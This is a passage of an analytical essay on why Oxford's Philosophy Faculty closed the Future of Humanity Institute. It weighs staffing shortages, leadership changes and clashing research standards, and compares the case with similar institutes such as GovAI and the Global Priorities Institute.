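Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that this confuses independence in research with cooperation over administration, and that an institute with strange ideas can still try to be easy to deal with in other ways. He isn't neutral, since he went on to run a similar institute at Cambridge that the other commenter had criticised. But he is surely right about the risk assessments, because filling one in doesn't make anyone's ideas more conventional. His distinction works less well for hiring, where the faculty's procedures affected who could do the research.

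### What Oxford has said

Oxford replied to Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, which Ough prints in full. The university said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson called this a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. Bostrom says the university told him more specifically that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

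Many people suspected that the controversy over an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996 was another reason for FHI's closure. In January 2023 he heard that a critic was about to release the email, so he published it himself with an apology. He had written in it that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Within months the faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts.

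Bostrom says he asked Oxford whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and that Oxford said it had not. The university hasn't disputed his account, but if it had closed the institute partly to avoid embarrassment, it would have had little reason to say so.

The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. Nor can the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been planning to give away large sums to protect the long-term future. His fraud came to light late in 2022 and embarrassed people connected with effective altruism. Both scandals may have made FHI harder to save. In 2019, before either scandal, FHI's staff drew up a list of things that could destroy the institute, and many of them suggested some form of administrative trouble.

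### What changed around 2018

Oxford was about 900 years old when it took FHI in and only about 1.4% older by 2018, so its age can't explain why the relationship broke down when it did. Several other things changed around that time.

The most obvious explanation is FHI's size. If a faculty office can process 12 appointments a year and the faculty needs six of them, an institute that wants two will get both, but one that wants 15 will get only six. Its staff may well conclude that the office has turned against them, even though no rule has changed and nobody has become more cautious. This fits the reason Bostrom says Oxford gave him.

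A lack of administrators may have been the immediate problem, but it doesn't explain why the faculty didn't hire more or let FHI do so. FHI had millions of pounds in the bank, which could presumably have paid for them. Tanya Singh, one of its senior administrators, had sometimes worked 22 hours a day. After she left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-timer who covered only a fraction of her hours.

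Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, and several former staff told Ough that relations then got worse. Timpson chose not to comment. Bostrom remembers a stream of new rules and procedures in 2019 and 2020, and wishes he had closed FHI himself at that point. Timpson may have made things worse, but he can't have started the trouble, because Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints are about earlier years.

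FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The disagreement probably mattered less while FHI was poor, because it had to write ordinary papers to win grants. Open Philanthropy's grant removed that need and let FHI take more intellectual risks. If Bowerman is right, it also made FHI less useful to the faculty by the faculty's own standards.

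FHI grew, its new money came in and the new chair took over, all within about two years. As with Amazon, the history of one organisation can't show how much each change mattered. Each probably worsened the effects of the others, since a bigger institute doing less conventional work would have needed more patience from the faculty just as its leadership changed.

### Similar institutes

Several similar institutes offer a partial check on these explanations.

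| Institute | Where it began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge, 2012 | Outlived FHI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Inside FHI, 2018 | Left Oxford in 2021 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 2018 | Closed in July 2025 |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 2021 | Still part of the faculty |

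The Cambridge centre studied much the same subject as FHI in a university almost as old. Its survival is further evidence that the age of the host university doesn't alone determine whether an institute lasts. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its founding executive director, so it may have lasted because he applied what he had learned at FHI. But its host and history also differed from FHI's, and comparing two institutes can't show how much each factor mattered.

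The Global Priorities Institute is a closer comparison because it belonged to the same faculty. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. In his book, Ough pointed out that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and called it less eccentric than FHI and "more academically legible". Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and its economics trainees went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Its job advertisement *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* shows that it even managed to recruit from outside philosophy. The partnership with the economics department may have made the post easier to arrange. Despite its title, the post was for experienced postdoctoral researchers rather than professors.

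The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Until then, its survival had looked like good evidence that conventional work protected an institute. It was not obviously short of money, since Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of nearly £2.4 million towards its running costs after February 2023. Its website lists its achievements but gives no reason for the closure. If the faculty wanted it closed, conventional work was not enough to protect it, but it may have closed because funders or staff moved on, in which case we can't infer anything about the faculty from the closure.

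The faculty was willing to take on some new institutes. According to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the Institute for Ethics in AI followed a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman and opened in February 2021, a few months after FHI's freeze began. *About the Institute* lists AI safety and governance among the institute's subjects. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a much stronger attachment to classical philosophy than FHI had.

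The faculty therefore seems unlikely to have opposed AI research, large donations or new institutes in general. It may have objected to FHI's kind of research, the way FHI worked, or both. The new institute also makes it more likely that the shortage of administrators was a choice, unless Schwarzman's donation paid for the institute's own administrators.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) shows what FHI might have gained by leaving Oxford. Sandberg writes that GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The immediate cause was that the university wouldn't let GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, keep his post while taking a senior job he had been offered at the AI company DeepMind. GovAI's leaders had already been considering independence because they expected it to involve much less administration.

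By the spring of 2026, GovAI listed at least 15 people in recruitment, operations and executive support, several times the number of researchers FHI started with. Leaving a university evidently doesn't remove the need for administrators, but GovAI can decide how many it needs, and they work for GovAI rather than for a faculty with other priorities. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, but were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

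Universities much younger than Oxford also close such institutes. University College London, which dates from 1826, decided to close its Institute of Advanced Studies in July 2026 after 11 years. Members told *The Cheese Grater* (2026), a student magazine, that they didn't know why, while *Times Higher Education* suggested that funding cuts were the reason. An institute that crosses disciplines may be especially easy to close because no single department loses much.

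### The case against the four premises

FHI's history provides little support for premise 1, that organisations add rules and approvals as they age. Bostrom reports a rise in rules, but it happened within a year or two, and he describes rules that affected one institute. That looks more like a reaction to FHI, or a change of management, than a slow build-up.

Bostrom sometimes blamed old habits. In a 2018 poem, he described Oxford as a wheel that takes a thousand years to turn and joked about its horror of setting a precedent, a fear Cornford had mocked at Cambridge in 1908. But he added that this inefficiency leaves hiding places where unusual things can grow. Weick made a similar point about loosely coupled organisations, and it fits FHI's first decade well. Oxford's size and slowness may have protected FHI while it was small enough to escape attention.

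Premise 2, that rules and approvals lead organisations to reject risky work, has more support. The forecasting project and the hiring restrictions are both examples, if the former staff described them accurately. The freeze is not an example, because it was a single decision to stop an institute from growing, and a university with hardly any rules could have made it just as easily.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on whose goals count. FHI brought the faculty a lot of administrative work, some embarrassment and fewer of the papers it valued, so closing the institute may have been sensible from the faculty's point of view. The university lost more, including a well-known research group and the chance to spend money that a donor had already given. The faculty bore most of the trouble while the benefits went to others, so its position was much like that of Thaler's managers.

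The loss to the rest of the world was smaller, because much of the work continued. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that AI companies, governments and non-profits now study topics that had once barely survived in one philosophy department. Some former staff joined Forethought, an independent organisation in Oxford, and Sandberg moved to a new institute in Stockholm. Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, has a post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to GovAI, so some of the research stayed in the university. But scattered researchers may not produce what they would have together. Sandberg and others thought FHI's value came largely from people with different training talking to each other every day.

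On premise 4, FHI's history suggests that a university department can sometimes act like a head office. In a loosely coupled university, a group that one department no longer wants should be able to move to another. FHI's leaders discussed a transfer to physics, but it never happened. Staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged the plan, though nobody has produced proof. If they were right, the faculty was able to block a move that would have relieved it of administering FHI.

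This case shows that slow administration can stop a project even when someone has offered to pay for it, but a single case can't establish how often this happens, or whether it happens more in old universities than in young ones. People tell FHI's story because it was famous and ended badly. Journalists would be much less likely to write about a group that did equally odd work for 19 years and got on well with its faculty.

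More cases would help show how often this happens. For FHI, the most useful missing evidence is the faculty's record of why it imposed the freeze. Minutes from 2020 that were mostly about unprocessed contracts would favour the explanation based on size, while minutes mostly about the quality of FHI's research would favour the explanation based on the two sides' different standards.

### Closing organisations after 20 years

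Sandberg was sad that FHI closed, but he didn't think that organisations should last forever. In his report he warned that they can lose sight of their mission and go on using resources that others could use better. In a more personal reflection, he mentioned a friend's suggestion that people should have to close every organisation after 20 years and, if it was still useful, create it again without the clutter it had built up.

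Limiting an organisation's lifespan is attractive if age makes organisations worse. Suppose a new organisation produces nothing for two years while it sets itself up, and its yearly output then falls steadily. Over 40 years, one organisation with no limit would have 38 productive years. Two successive organisations that lasted 20 years each would have only 36, but all of them would be in the more productive early period. A 20-year limit would increase total output if output fell each year by more than about 0.5% of its starting level.

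That threshold is low, but the calculation assumes that the replacement starts afresh and doesn't copy its neighbours. A limit also wouldn't help much if size were the problem, because a successful replacement would grow too.

A fixed end date would also change how people behave as it approached. Few would start a ten-year project in year 15. Staff worried about their next job might turn to conventional papers, as Arbesman described. The rule could hardly apply to universities themselves, since part of what Oxford gave FHI was a reputation built over centuries.

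Under the friend's rule, FHI would have reached the limit in 2025, and Oxford would then have had to ask whether the research was still worth doing and, if so, who should house it. Oxford has never said publicly how it would answer those questions, which are separate from whether the philosophy faculty had time to manage the institute.
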